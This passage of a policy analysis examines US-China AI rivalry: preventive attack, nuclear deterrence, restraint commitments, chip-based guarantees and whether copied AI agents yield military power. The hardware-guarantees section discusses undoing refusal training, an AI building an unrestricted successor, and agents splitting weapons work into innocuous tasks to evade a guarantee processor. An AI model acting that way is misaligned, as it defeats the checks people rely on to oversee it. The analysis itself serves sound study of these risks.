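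Pimpale doubts that the rival could keep up in a long contest, because the leader might pay less for each interceptor than the rival pays for each missile. But many of the rival's cheapest measures involve no missiles. For example, it can build decoy launchers from plywood for very little money, with or without AI.

### What Chinese researchers fear

The rival in most of these arguments is China, and many Chinese military researchers worry that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. That was the main concern Chris Buckley found when he reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies for a *New York Times* report of 23 November 2026, which Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*.

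Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing estimated that AI could cut the time the United States takes to make a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. In this scenario, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, AI would change the information that reaches the people who give the order to fire, before they give it.

A rough calculation suggests how a faster decision to strike would affect a launcher crew. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour, and an American missile takes ten minutes to arrive. If the Americans take 15 minutes to decide, the launcher has 25 minutes to move and could be anywhere within 25 kilometres, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. If they take 90 seconds, the area shrinks to about 415 square kilometres, about a twelfth of what it would be with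 a 30-minute decision. The crew would be much less safe, but they would still have the missile's flight time in which to get away, unless the Americans could keep tracking the launcher and correct the missile's course.

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng explained the fear in more detail in an earlier report from Tsinghua University, written in 2018, which Saalman describes in a study published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They argued that AI can cause instability just by making a country's retaliation less credible, even if the country can still retaliate. They expected leaders to feel more pressure to strike first, and weaker states to build more dangerous weapons. Their remedies included attacking the enemy's sensors, deceiving its AI and hardening missile silos.

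Some of these writers also see benefits. The same report suggested that better reconnaissance could give governments more reliable information about each other when they don't trust each other's word. An academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and help verify arms control agreements.

Saalman notes that Chinese analyses draw heavily on Western writing and American technology. Some of the fear in them may therefore come from the same American articles that Fearon is criticising, which makes them weak evidence that AI can find the missiles. They are much better evidence of what advisers to the Chinese military believe, which matters because a government acts on its beliefs.

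China's arsenal is growing in any case. China has about 620 warheads, according to Federation of American Scientists figures reported by Stanciuc, and is forecast to have about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each deploy around 1,800. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda et al., 2026) describes three new fields of silos for solid-fuel missiles and more silos for the older DF-5. China has built about 320 new silos in total, and in July 2026 it tested a long-range missile from a submarine.

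The silos show how numbers can protect a force whose location everyone knows. Even if the United States had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 320 silos, it would have only a 4 per cent chance of destroying them all. Sending two warheads to each would use 640, more than a third of those it has deployed. Liang (2026) reports that American intelligence believes China has put missiles in only about a third of the silos at its new bases. Unless the Americans knew which silos were empty, they would have to attack them all, so the empty ones serve as decoys.

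AI doesn't explain all of this. China was already building the silo fields in 2021, and its government says it keeps its forces at the minimum that national security requires. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) writes that China has sought a secure second strike for decades, but that its leaders see the core problems with Washington as political and want the United States to accept the legitimacy of their political system. If Zhao is right, better decoys, more silos and arguments that its missiles are safe from AI won't fully reassure Beijing.

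### What a partial threat can do

Fearon concedes that AI might improve a state's chances in a first strike without making success reliable. He doubts that this would lead to a planned attack, because so much could go wrong and the gains would rarely justify the risk. He is more worried about a severe crisis or the early days of a war, when even a modest improvement could intensify the reciprocal fear that Schelling described.

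He also expects the threatened state to restore its ability to retaliate, and accepts that the resulting arms race could be costly and dangerous. Decoys, tunnels and quieter submarines would calm both sides, because a government can wait if it knows its weapons would survive an attack. Launching on warning, automatic retaliation and hidden bombs also preserve the threat of punishment, but they leave less time to discover a mistake or less control over the weapons. Pimpale expects major powers to expand their arsenals and shorten their decision times before anyone has finished building the systems they fear.

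Even if the American government trusted Fearon's argument, it could still face this danger if Chinese planners did not. If China adds missiles because its planners fear American AI, officials in Washington may respond by buying more sensors and interceptors. Those purchases would give the Chinese planners more reason to be afraid.

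## The view that restraint, reassurance and resilience can prevent a war

A rival that expects to lose its independence to the leading state's AI has a reason to attack. Larger nuclear arsenals and threats of sabotage don't remove that reason, and they give the leading state something new to fear. Some strategists would rather weaken the reason, or leave the rival with so little chance of success that it doesn't try. Karl Mueller of RAND sorts their options into three groups in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A state can make a preventive attack unlikely to succeed, raise the harm the attacker would suffer, or make peace more attractive.

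Each option changes a term in the earlier formula for preventive attack. A rival attacks if s × d × L is greater than W, where s is the chance that the attack stops the leader's programme, d is the chance that the lead becomes decisive, L is what the rival loses if it does, and W is what the rival loses by attacking. In the earlier case where the rival attacks, s is 0.9, d is 0.8 and L is 100, which gives 72, while W is 60. The rival would wait if better defences cut s to 0.7, if the fear of retaliation raised W to 80, or if reassurance cut L to 80.

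### Mueller's three strategies

Mueller calls the first strategy "protect and preempt". The leader can intercept attacks, hide its data centres, harden them, or spread them over many sites, including some in allied countries. These measures work whatever the rival thinks of the leader's intentions, but they require resources up front and slow the leader's progress. The leader also has a lot to protect, because an attacker can target chip factories, power lines, software or researchers, and will choose whatever is left exposed. Mueller also includes attacks on the rival's means of attack in this strategy, though these could start the war they are meant to prevent.

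Defences deter a government only if it would lose something by attacking. A government that would lose almost nothing by attempting a hack may as well try, even if it will probably fail.

The second strategy, "threaten and respond", aims to deter an attack by threatening retaliation. Mueller doubts that an equal reply would be enough, because a state losing the race might accept the loss of its own AI assets in exchange for destroying the leader's more valuable ones. The leader therefore has to threaten something worse. Its nuclear and conventional forces probably already discourage a large missile attack on its data centres. But nobody would believe a threat of nuclear retaliation below some level of harm, and neither side knows exactly what that level is. The leader could make escalation more believable by putting data centres near cities, which is the opposite of what MAIM recommends.

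Retaliation also requires the leader to know who attacked. Suppose the leader would inflict a loss of 60 on the rival in response, but had only a one in ten chance of identifying it. The expected punishment is then 6. With d and L as before, a covert attack with only a 10 per cent chance of stopping the programme reduces the rival's expected loss by 8, so it is worth trying. If the leader could identify the attacker half the time, the expected punishment would be 30, and the attack would need a better than 37 per cent chance of success. Mueller points out that attacks subtle enough to hide usually do less damage, but he still considers the ability to trace them plainly desirable. He counts it among a fair number of measures that help one strategy without doing much to undermine the others.

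The third strategy is "reassure and reward". Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel similarly desperate. The leading state could offer joint development or technology exchange, open its programme to outside scrutiny, or deliberately leave its data centres vulnerable. A multinational project might help even if it excluded China, provided Beijing thought that allies would moderate America's behaviour. Rewards work best if they continue only as long as both sides behave well.

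A state can't fully pursue all three strategies at once. It can't be both well protected and vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, and sharing technology may make the rival less suspicious but better able to attack. Mueller's simplest recommendation is that the leading state shouldn't exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. This is hard to follow because AI companies want to impress investors, and they are heard much more than the government on the subject.

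He also cautions that Beijing may not want to attack. It could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it can, and expect to use the technology better.

### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr thinks the debate about preventive attack rests on a mistaken picture of how superintelligence will arrive. He expects many small steps and very uneven progress. In biology and strategic decision-making, for example, causes are so tangled that far greater intelligence may bring only modest gains, and even a brilliant discovery has to be validated and manufactured. Neither state would suddenly become able to impose its will, so its rival would have no obvious moment to attack. He does expect other dangers, including AI-designed pathogens, cyberattacks on infrastructure and AI that escapes control. Few of these would come from a rival government, and bombing its data centres would not remove them.

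Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements. The United States and China would formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and would back the promise with transparency and with restraint in using new capabilities. They would invest heavily in intelligence on each other's programmes. Each would keep developing AI to avoid falling decisively behind. The fourth element, which he considers most important, is to make their AI infrastructure and societies resilient through dispersed data centres, much better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and practice in working with damaged systems.

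Mazarr doesn't expect promises to achieve much by themselves, because the two governments trust each other too little. In the simplest game that Root analyses, each side would sabotage the other regardless of what it had promised. But promises could be a basis for cooperation on dangers that both governments fear, such as terrorists with biological weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) finds a modest precedent in the two countries' November 2024 agreement that people, rather than AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

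Of the three, resilience is meant to contribute most to preventing a war. Mazarr attributes the Cold War peace to each side's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack, and criticizes MAIM for replacing that confidence with a standing threat to attack first. If a state could survive an attack on its AI and still respond with a wide range of tools, nobody could expect to get away with attacking it.

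The proposal depends heavily on gradual progress, and Mazarr acknowledges that a single, profound threshold could change his conclusions. He wrote in February 2026 that Chinese experts saw no moment of serious disadvantage approaching. Chinese military studies reported in November 2026 showed more anxiety, at least about the safety of China's missiles. His third element is also a problem if only the leader has an AI workforce, because telling the rival to stay level doesn't help if it can't. Resilient Equilibrium therefore suits two states that are close in capability better than a leader and a rival that has fallen far behind.

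### AGI Rideout

In nuclear planning, a force that can ride out an attack and respond afterwards does not need to launch on warning. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI. Under their strategy, the United States would first make sure it avoided disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology took, and keep as many options open as possible for later. It would not try to win the race or slow it down. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as they change.

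AGI Rideout is designed to work whatever course AI development takes, so it depends less on gradual progress than Mazarr's proposal does. It also doesn't require a definition of AGI. In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller says that most of the argument applies to any advanced AI with similar abilities, whether or not it is a single general system. Frelinger adds that governments are reacting to expectations about the future, which leaves a lot of room for misunderstanding and for fears they create themselves.

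The advice is addressed to the United States, but it may be even more useful to a state that is behind. When the leader becomes more resilient, an attack is less likely to work, so s falls. When the rival becomes more resilient, it would lose less if the leader pulled ahead, so L falls. The rival would then have less reason to attack, even if it distrusted every promise the leader made.

### Whether resilience reassures a rival

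RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Mueller argues that many resilience measures pose little or no threat to anyone because they add almost nothing to a state's power to attack. Backup generators at hospitals are one example.

But a state that would suffer less in a war also has less reason to avoid one. *Demonstrating Restraint* takes an example from research on how states signal their intentions. A government that builds bomb shelters spends money now and gets some benefit back, in lives and property saved, only if it fights, so building them signals a readiness to fight. The earlier formula for nuclear brinkmanship raises the same worry. If resilience cut D, the leader's loss in a nuclear war, from 100 to 50, the risk the leader would accept for a prize worth 10 would rise from about 9 to about 17 per cent.

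How much this should worry a nuclear-armed rival depends on which losses the leader has reduced. Spare data centres and better cybersecurity would do little to protect a city from a warhead, so they hardly change D. Missile interceptors might change it a lot. AGI Rideout includes both kinds of measure, because countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces could mean anything from jamming small drones to defending against ballistic missiles. Mueller's reassuring judgement applies much better to drone jammers than to missile defences.

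Resilience could also widen the gap between the two states in peacetime. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) finds that even modest advantages in resilience could compound into a decisive competitive edge in a world where AI accidents are normal. That is a good reason to invest in resilience, but it would do little to reassure a rival whose main fear is falling behind. The leader could share some of the benefit, for instance by publishing fixes for flaws that its agents find in widely used software. It would then lose the chance to use those flaws against the rival, which is partly why the rival might trust the gesture.

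### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* addresses a harder case. The United States may be about to gain a decisive advantage, and wants other governments to believe that it won't use it to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". The United States would keep the advantage and promise not to exploit it. (The word "restraint" has a different meaning in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. There it refers to a foreign policy of fewer military commitments, under which a rival's lead in AI matters only if it endangers the American homeland.)

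The leading state's promise of restraint is hard to believe because a penalty that would deter it from breaking the promise today may not deter it once it is dominant. This is Fearon's commitment problem. The state's intentions may also change, since a new president may be more aggressive, or the current one may become so once domination looks easy.

The leader can't prove its good faith by spending money. Suppose a preventive war would cost the leader 20. A leader with no wish to dominate would pay up to 20 to avoid it. An aggressive leader that expected to gain 100 from domination would pay up to 120, because peace would also give it time to finish the project. The aggressive leader would match any payment the peaceful one was willing to make, so the rival learns nothing from the payment.

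Public promises are a little better, since breaking them damages a government's reputation. In the paper's model, a promise works only if even an aggressive leader would lose more by breaking it than they would gain from domination. Reputational damage may well fall short of that, because American voters may not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and foreign governments mostly punish a state through their later dealings with it, which a dominant state may not need.

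The leading state could instead arrange to lose something valuable if it broke its word. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely for ordinary work, and accept that the host might seize or destroy them if it attacked or coerced anyone. An aggressive state might try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to attack both its main target and the host at the same time.

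*Demonstrating Restraint* also lists several measures that don't require new technology. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI is supposed to behave. Congress could demand more oversight of secret weapons programmes and of decisions to use force, but it would have to word the requirements so that they covered AI-directed attacks. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. That definition could exclude a first strike by AI-directed weapons, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon. New rules might also backfire if they led other countries to think that the United States was already developing such weapons.

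More speculatively, engineers could build "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. These would need a reliable way to tell who had started a war, and both sides would have reasons to deceive them. A missile that disables itself on entering the rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only need to detect its own location. The leader could also connect its military data centres to a switch that cut their power if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked similarly: a complaint started a countdown, after which United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. According to the paper, however, the United States is very unlikely to accept limits like these today.

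### Confident enough, for long enough

The strongest argument in *Demonstrating Restraint* is that the leading state may not need to make a completely credible promise of restraint. A rival may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to dominate others, and each doubt makes it easier for the rival to wait rather than attack.

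Suppose a preventive attack is sure to work and would leave the rival 20 units worse off, while being trampled would leave it 100 units worse off. The rival waits as long as it thinks the chance of being trampled is no more than 20 per cent. If it is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage, reassurance has to lower its estimate of the chance of misuse to 20 per cent or less. But if the rival sees only a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States will achieve it if it is, the rival would wait even if it put the chance of misuse at 80 per cent.

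If the rival expects to catch up or find some other protection, the reassurance also needs to last only until then. Suppose the rival is certain that the United States already has the advantage, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each year that an aggressive government will come to power there and use it. The risk is about 19 per cent over four years and 23 per cent over five, so with the same threshold of 20 per cent, the rival could tolerate being behind for four years but not for five.

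These figures are illustrative, and a leader wouldn't know a rival's real ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a government may learn too late that its reassurance has failed. RAND has started to use a game called Breakwater to study how beliefs about the pace of AI progress affect players' willingness to take risks (*Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026).

### An advantage that grows after the promise

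The ability to copy AI agents weakens both parts of this argument. A rival may doubt that one million agents can give the leader a decisive advantage, but it would have less reason to doubt it if the leader had ten million a year later. It would also have less reason to expect to catch up.

A fixed penalty would become less effective over the same period. Suppose the leader would forfeit 100 by breaking its promise, and domination would be worth 50 to it when it makes the promise. The penalty is then large enough to deter it. If a larger workforce and the weapons it designs later raise the value of domination to 200, the penalty becomes too small, even though nobody has broken any rule. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the leader could add to the deposit as its economy grows, or deposit things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

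Chips may be a better deposit than money or artefacts when the leader's advantage is copied agents, because every running copy needs them. If the leader always kept half its chips abroad, it would lose half its agents by breaking its promise, however many it had. But it would have to keep sending chips abroad as it built more, and a rival would be alarmed if the shipments stopped. Seizing the chips also wouldn't remove any weapons the agents had already designed.

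The paper concludes that if a rival is confident that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it, making a credible promise looks very difficult, though many measures combined with technical breakthroughs might achieve it. The AI's ability to copy itself makes this situation more likely. The leader would therefore do better to offer reassurance early, while the rival still has doubts and the deposit still has value.

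### Guarantees built into chips

The leading state's promises about AI would be more convincing if it could prove it was keeping them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting AI chips with a second, smaller processor inside a secure enclosure. This guarantee processor could show outsiders what the chip had done and limit what it could do in future. The device would disable itself if someone tampered with it.

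Rival states would have to trust the processor, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that they could do so without trusting each other. Each side could design its own version, and every chip would carry both and lock if they disagreed. An international body would supervise production and take apart a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. At that rate, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of sampling at least one of 1,000 rigged devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. A single compromised device might be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the system, although running a million copies of it would still require a large stock of unregulated chips.

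Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of assurance such chips could provide. Balance of power guarantees would stop one state's AI from getting too far ahead of everyone else's. Sovereignty guarantees would let a state lead but stop it from using its AI to threaten another state's independence. A rival would presumably prefer the first, because it would never be at the leader's mercy, while a leader would find the second easier to accept.

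An AI that can reconfigure itself is a serious problem for any guarantee that depends on software. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but anyone with access to the model weights can cheaply undo that training. The leading state would have to prove both that its AI refused to help trample other countries and that nobody, including the AI, had altered it since. The AI might also help to build a successor without the limit. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers a chain in which each system refuses to work on any successor that lacks the same guarantee, but expects this to be extremely hard to build, and dangerous if it worked. Engineers might be unable to correct an AI with the wrong goals, and whoever wrote the first set of principles could lock in bad ones.

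Hardware guarantees should hold up better, because the guarantee processor doesn't need the AI's cooperation. However, it can enforce only rules it can check. It can count calculations however the agents organise themselves, but it would have much more trouble recognising a threat to another country's sovereignty, since agents could divide a weapons project into hundreds of tasks that each looked like ordinary science. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes the related point that AI with no obviously threatening abilities could still do research that leads to threatening weapons.

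A balance of power guarantee based on computing power is therefore more likely to survive self-reconfiguration than a sovereignty guarantee. It would still go out of date, because agents that find better algorithms can do more with the same chips. Aarne and Petrie expect states to monitor the technical thresholds and renegotiate them. If the leader's agents improved quickly, the rival could be in danger before the next round of talks, even if all the chips were still being used within the agreed rules. The hardware needed for such a guarantee doesn't exist yet, and *Demonstrating Restraint* cites an estimate that it might take several years to develop.

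## Whether a copied AI workforce becomes lasting military power

The four views rest on different guesses about how much power a lead in AI would give the leading state. If a million copied agents would soon produce a lasting military advantage, the rival has good reason to fear them. If factories, tests and slow organisations prevent most of the gain, or the rival catches up within a year, it can probably safely wait. In the earlier formula for preventive attack, this disagreement is over d, the chance that the lead becomes decisive.

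### The labour of one copy

A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so an AI copy that runs continuously does about 4.4 person-years of work in a year at human speed, and about 44 at ten times human speed. A million of the faster copies would do about 44 million.

Extra copies help only with work they can share. Suppose a job takes a person 2,000 hours and each step depends on the one before. A single copy running continuously would need 83 days at human speed, or eight days at ten times that speed, and a thousand copies couldn't finish any sooner.

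The arithmetic also holds only if a copy succeeds as often as a person would. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found similar growth under strict limits on cost, so heavier spending on each task doesn't fully explain the trend.

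An AI that succeeds at a task half the time can still be useful if a computer can check the results. Four copies can try the same task at once, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94 per cent. This assumes that their failures are independent, which is optimistic for copies of one model. If nobody can tell good answers from bad ones, nobody knows which of the four to use. An unchecked job that requires ten such tasks in a row would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

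So copying is most valuable where success is easy to verify, and METR's tests suggest that models are also better at that kind of work. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A general staff does a lot of work that is similarly hard to verify.

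AI agents appear less capable in ordinary work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. Naam uses similar data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice and that the gap is widening. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but METR's 27-hour horizon is about nine times the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete nearly half the time.

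At a success rate of 46 per cent, a copy's 4.4 person-years of effort yield about two person-years of finished work, and somebody has to find the failures. If people spent one hour checking every 20 hours of work, a million copies at human speed would need about 220,000 full-time reviewers, a large staff for any ministry of defence to recruit and clear for secret work.

### How many copies a country can run

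Copying a model takes few resources, but inference compute limits how many copies can run at once. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, provides a basis for estimating that number. It calculates how many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, Nvidia's Blackwell chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a strong open model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Blackwell was Nvidia's most advanced line of chips at the end of 2025.

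The number of tokens the chips can produce depends mostly on the length of each request. They could produce 20 billion tokens a second with short requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, which are more like a long agent task. The table uses the lower figure and assumes each copy runs at 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed users find acceptable.

| Assumption | Copies running at once |
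|---|---|
| The world's Blackwell chips, end of 2025: 500 million tokens a second, divided by 35 | 14 million |
| Blackwell chips are 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power | 36 million |
| American firms own 71 per cent of the total | 25 million |
| Capacity grows 3.4 times in the following year | 86 million |
| The best agents need ten times as much computing power as Kimi K2.6 | 8.6 million |
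| The government takes a tenth of the chips | 860,000 |

The 3.4 comes from the same study. The 71 per cent is Epoch AI's estimate of the share held by five American companies, some of whose data centres are abroad. The last two assumptions are guesses. The second step is optimistic because older chips generate text less efficiently. The growth rate may be too low, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 finding that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year. If agents needed only short requests, the final figure would be 40 times higher, or about 34 million.

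The leader in the first section's hypothetical case could therefore plausibly find enough chips today to run its million agents. In October 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the current build-out could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. But the leader lacks agents good enough to keep that many busy with useful work.

A copy in this calculation is also only a stream of text, which may be worth more or less than a worker. At 35 tokens a second, it produces about three million tokens a day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, which Epoch AI converts to about five million tokens of output from one of Anthropic's models. One such engineer can therefore already use more output than one copy produces.

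Pruet and colleagues call a country's total computing power for running AI its National Inference Compute. Their companion measure, Compute Mobilization Latency, is how long a government would need to take over that computing power, and it may matter more in a crisis. Firms already use most of the chips, and Epoch AI estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. Epoch AI also found that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading laboratories, so an American president who wanted a tenth of it would have to deal with many owners and cut off some of their customers. A rival with fewer chips might do better for the first few weeks if its army could commandeer them overnight.

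### Falling costs

The same chips can do more each year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye calculate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. If military work followed that trend, a workforce that needed a tenth of America's chips this year would need less than a hundredth next year.

The cost of military AI work may not fall as fast as the trend suggests. The five benchmarks in Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), cover mathematics, science and games of skill, which are all easy to score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that costs fall only about five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.2 on another. The cost of reaching a given level of performance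 also falls more slowly over time. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish report on Epoch AI's findings, it drops by 66 per cent a quarter at first and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Sustained for a full year, the first rate would cut costs 75-fold and the second less than fivefold.

As costs fall, the leader can run many more agents of today's quality, or better ones for the same money. But an ability that costs the leader $1 billion this year would cost a rival that knows how to reproduce it about $77 million next year and $6 million the year after. The leader's advantage in any one ability is therefore brief, and the leader has to keep finding new abilities to stay ahead.

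### Where the labour becomes power

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study that Pruet and colleagues cite, divides war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Copied labour helps more in some of these than in others. The contest between hiding and finding determines whether a disarming nuclear strike could work. In the other three, the benefit of copied labour depends largely on how much of the work a computer can do and check without acting in the physical world.

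Cyber operations need the least from the physical world. An agent that finds a flaw in a program can write code to exploit it, test the code on a copy of the program, and know within seconds whether it works. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos model, which suggests that AI already finds flaws on a large scale. But disclosure usually leads to repair, so some of this labour strengthens defence. Polls from June and September 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* show no detectable rise in the share of American adults who suffered a cyber incident. Those polls are weak evidence of what a state could do to an army's networks, because a state that finds a valuable flaw is likely to keep it secret until a war.

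Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that even a much better cyber force could leave an enemy defenceless. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Weisiger points out that Russia has had every incentive to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and has not disabled the country. Russia's hackers are human, so this example is a weaker guide to what a million AI agents could do. Weisiger's argument about air gaps is stronger, because extra copies do little to help an attacker cross them, as is also true of nuclear command networks.

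AI agents can speed up only part of weapons research. They can read papers, run simulations and propose designs, but somebody still has to build and test the weapon. Suppose a new sensor takes ten years to develop, with four spent on analysis and design and six on building and testing. If AI did the analysis and design ten times faster, the sensor would take 6.4 years, and even if AI did them instantly, it would take six. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* accordingly expects the physical side of research to advance proportionally less than the digital side by the end of the decade, but adds that the delay would give people strong reasons to speed up the physical side too, for instance with more laboratories. Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher, told IEEE Spectrum that even very clever AI might have to wait for hardware and robotics, but that growth well short of an explosion could still be hard for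 the world to handle.

AI companies offer the best evidence of how extra labour turns into results, because their research is mostly digital and they use AI more than anyone. Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). But the company's progress on benchmarks became only about 1.9 times as fast (with a range of 1.5 to 2.8), which is roughly what would happen if AI made half the work 12 times faster and didn't change the other half. The comparison is inexact because the twelvefold figure comes from informal polls and interviews and describes the newest model, while the 1.9 covers a whole year. Still, if the gap between individual productivity and overall progress is this large in software, it is probably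 larger in a missile programme.

Both figures come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A thousand AI agents could compare more military plans in an hour than a human staff could in a month, but Weisiger objects that an enemy can make itself unpredictable. Suppose a general can attack by one of two roads and the defender has enough troops to hold only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attack succeeds half the time, however skilled the general is. Weisiger's example is the German victory over France in 1940. The German plan worked, but if French and British commanders had understood it sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AI might have identified the plan as the best one available, but it would still have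 been risky.

The coin toss doesn't help if the AI can watch the troops take up their positions, just as Fearon's dice don't help if it can watch the missile launchers move. If the AI found a third road, the defender would have too few troops for any strategy to work well. People are also bad at acting randomly, and armies follow timetables, which makes them easier to predict. So Weisiger is right that intelligence can't guarantee victory, but he may underestimate how often a better-informed planner could avoid guessing.

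Commanders also have to act on the plan. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compares the armed forces to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. He thinks AI's military impact depends less on the technology than on how well the armed forces absorb it.

An army can copy drone software to every aircraft at once, but factories have to build the aircraft. Suppose the leading state launches 10,000 drones a month and AI raises its hit rate from 20 to 40 per cent, giving it 4,000 hits instead of 2,000. A rival whose hit rate is still 20 per cent can match that by launching 20,000. If the rival also uses nets and better jammers to push the leader's hit rate back to 20 per cent, the leader has lost its advantage. Weisiger describes both sides in Ukraine using such countermeasures, and notes that modern armies have so much firepower that nothing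 valuable survives for long near the front. How fast a state can replace its losses then limits how much military advantage its AI provides.

Better AI would still widen the gap between a modern army and a poor one. Weisiger expects smaller gains against a strong opponent, partly because AI well short of AGI can give an army much of the benefit of speed. He also thinks well-supplied defensive positions would become even harder to take. If so, AI would favour defence on land and ease Jervis's security dilemma there.

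The United States is reorganising to use more of these weapons. In December 2026 the news site DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon was setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes, and that an internal memo of 30 November gave 1 October 2027 as the target date for it to begin operating. Ten months is quick for a new military organisation, but if METR's trend continues, AI time horizons will grow about sevenfold in that time, so the command could open with plans written for much weaker AI. This fits Danzig's point about absorption. The command is less clearly a case of arms racing, since a government might merge scattered programmes only to stop them duplicating each other's work, though Chinese planners may still treat it as part of a build-up.

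### When both sides adapt

Ukraine's drone war is a contest between organisations that keep changing their methods. Agents that can reconfigure themselves would speed up that contest, though it isn't obvious who would gain. The effect would be greatest in cyberspace, where a change of method may need only new code.

Suppose an attacker needs A days to find a new way into a network after the defender closes the last one, and the defender needs B days to discover and close it. Over a long contest, the attacker is inside for a share of the time equal to

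B / (A + B).

If both sides need 30 days, the attacker has access half of the time. If only the attacker has agents that can reconfigure themselves, and they cut the time it needs to three days, the share rises to 91 per cent. It falls to 9 per cent if only the defender has them, and returns to 50 per cent if both do.

The last case resembles the beginning, except that the attacker now gets three days of access at a time instead of 30. An operation that needed a week of uninterrupted access would no longer work. The shorter window may discourage careful, long-planned attacks, but it could tempt a state that has found a way in to use it at once.

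The defender's job is also likely to be slower. Agents may write a repair in minutes, but the armed forces have to install it on ships at sea and on machines they deliberately keep off the internet. If installation takes 14 days however fast the agents work, an attacker that needs three days to find each new opening would have access 82 per cent of the time. A state with better AI than its rival could therefore still be more exposed if its equipment is harder to update.

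All of this depends on agents learning from recent experience. In July 2026 Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether AI gets better at a complex board game by playing it, and concluded that models struggle to learn from experience. Newer models may do better. But although agents are already quite good at trying many variations of an attack until one works, that is different from understanding why an opponent's behaviour has changed. Weisiger expects a new military AI to have blind spots that a motivated enemy would find and exploit. An enemy that found one could exploit it in every copy that shared it.

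### How long a lead lasts

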